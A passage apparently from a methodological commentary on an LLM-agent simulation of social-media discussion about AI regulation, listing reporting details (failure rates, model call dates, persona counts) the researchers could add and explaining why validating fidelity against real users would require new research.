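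The researchers could fill several blanks in a few minutes. Counting the agents with each view in the persona file would let readers check the chance share properly. The logs contain the full prompt, the raw reply and whether the program could read it, so the failure rate should be easy to calculate. They should also show how often agents tried to answer a post that wasn't in their feed, which matters because each such attempt removes an interaction from the results.

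The researchers should also find it easy to supply the source of the bios, the number of networks per condition and the dates of the model calls. An outsider may be unable to recover the dates later. The dates matter most if "gpt-5.2" referred to more than one version during the study.

Filling in the fidelity entry would take new research. Researchers would have to find real users who had discussed AI regulation, determine their views without relying on their posts, and record whom they replied to. Ideally, they would also know which posts each user had seen, since users can't reply to posts that never appeared in their feeds. Platforms rarely give researchers this information, so "none" may remain the accurate entry for some time.
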